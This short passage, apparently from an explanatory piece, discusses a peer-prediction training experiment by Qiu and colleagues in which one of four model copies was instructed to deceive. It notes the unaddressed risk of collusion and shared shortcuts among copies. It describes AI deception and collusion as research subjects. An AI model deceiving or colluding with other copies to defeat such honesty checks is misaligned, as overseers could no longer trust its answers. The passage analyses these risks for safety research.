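In the training experiment, three of the four participants had no instruction to deceive, so an honest answer usually appeared alongside other honest answers. Peer prediction's theoretical guarantees are strongest in that situation. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely to future research. The participants were also copies of the same model, so they may make the same mistakes, which raises the problem of shared shortcuts again.
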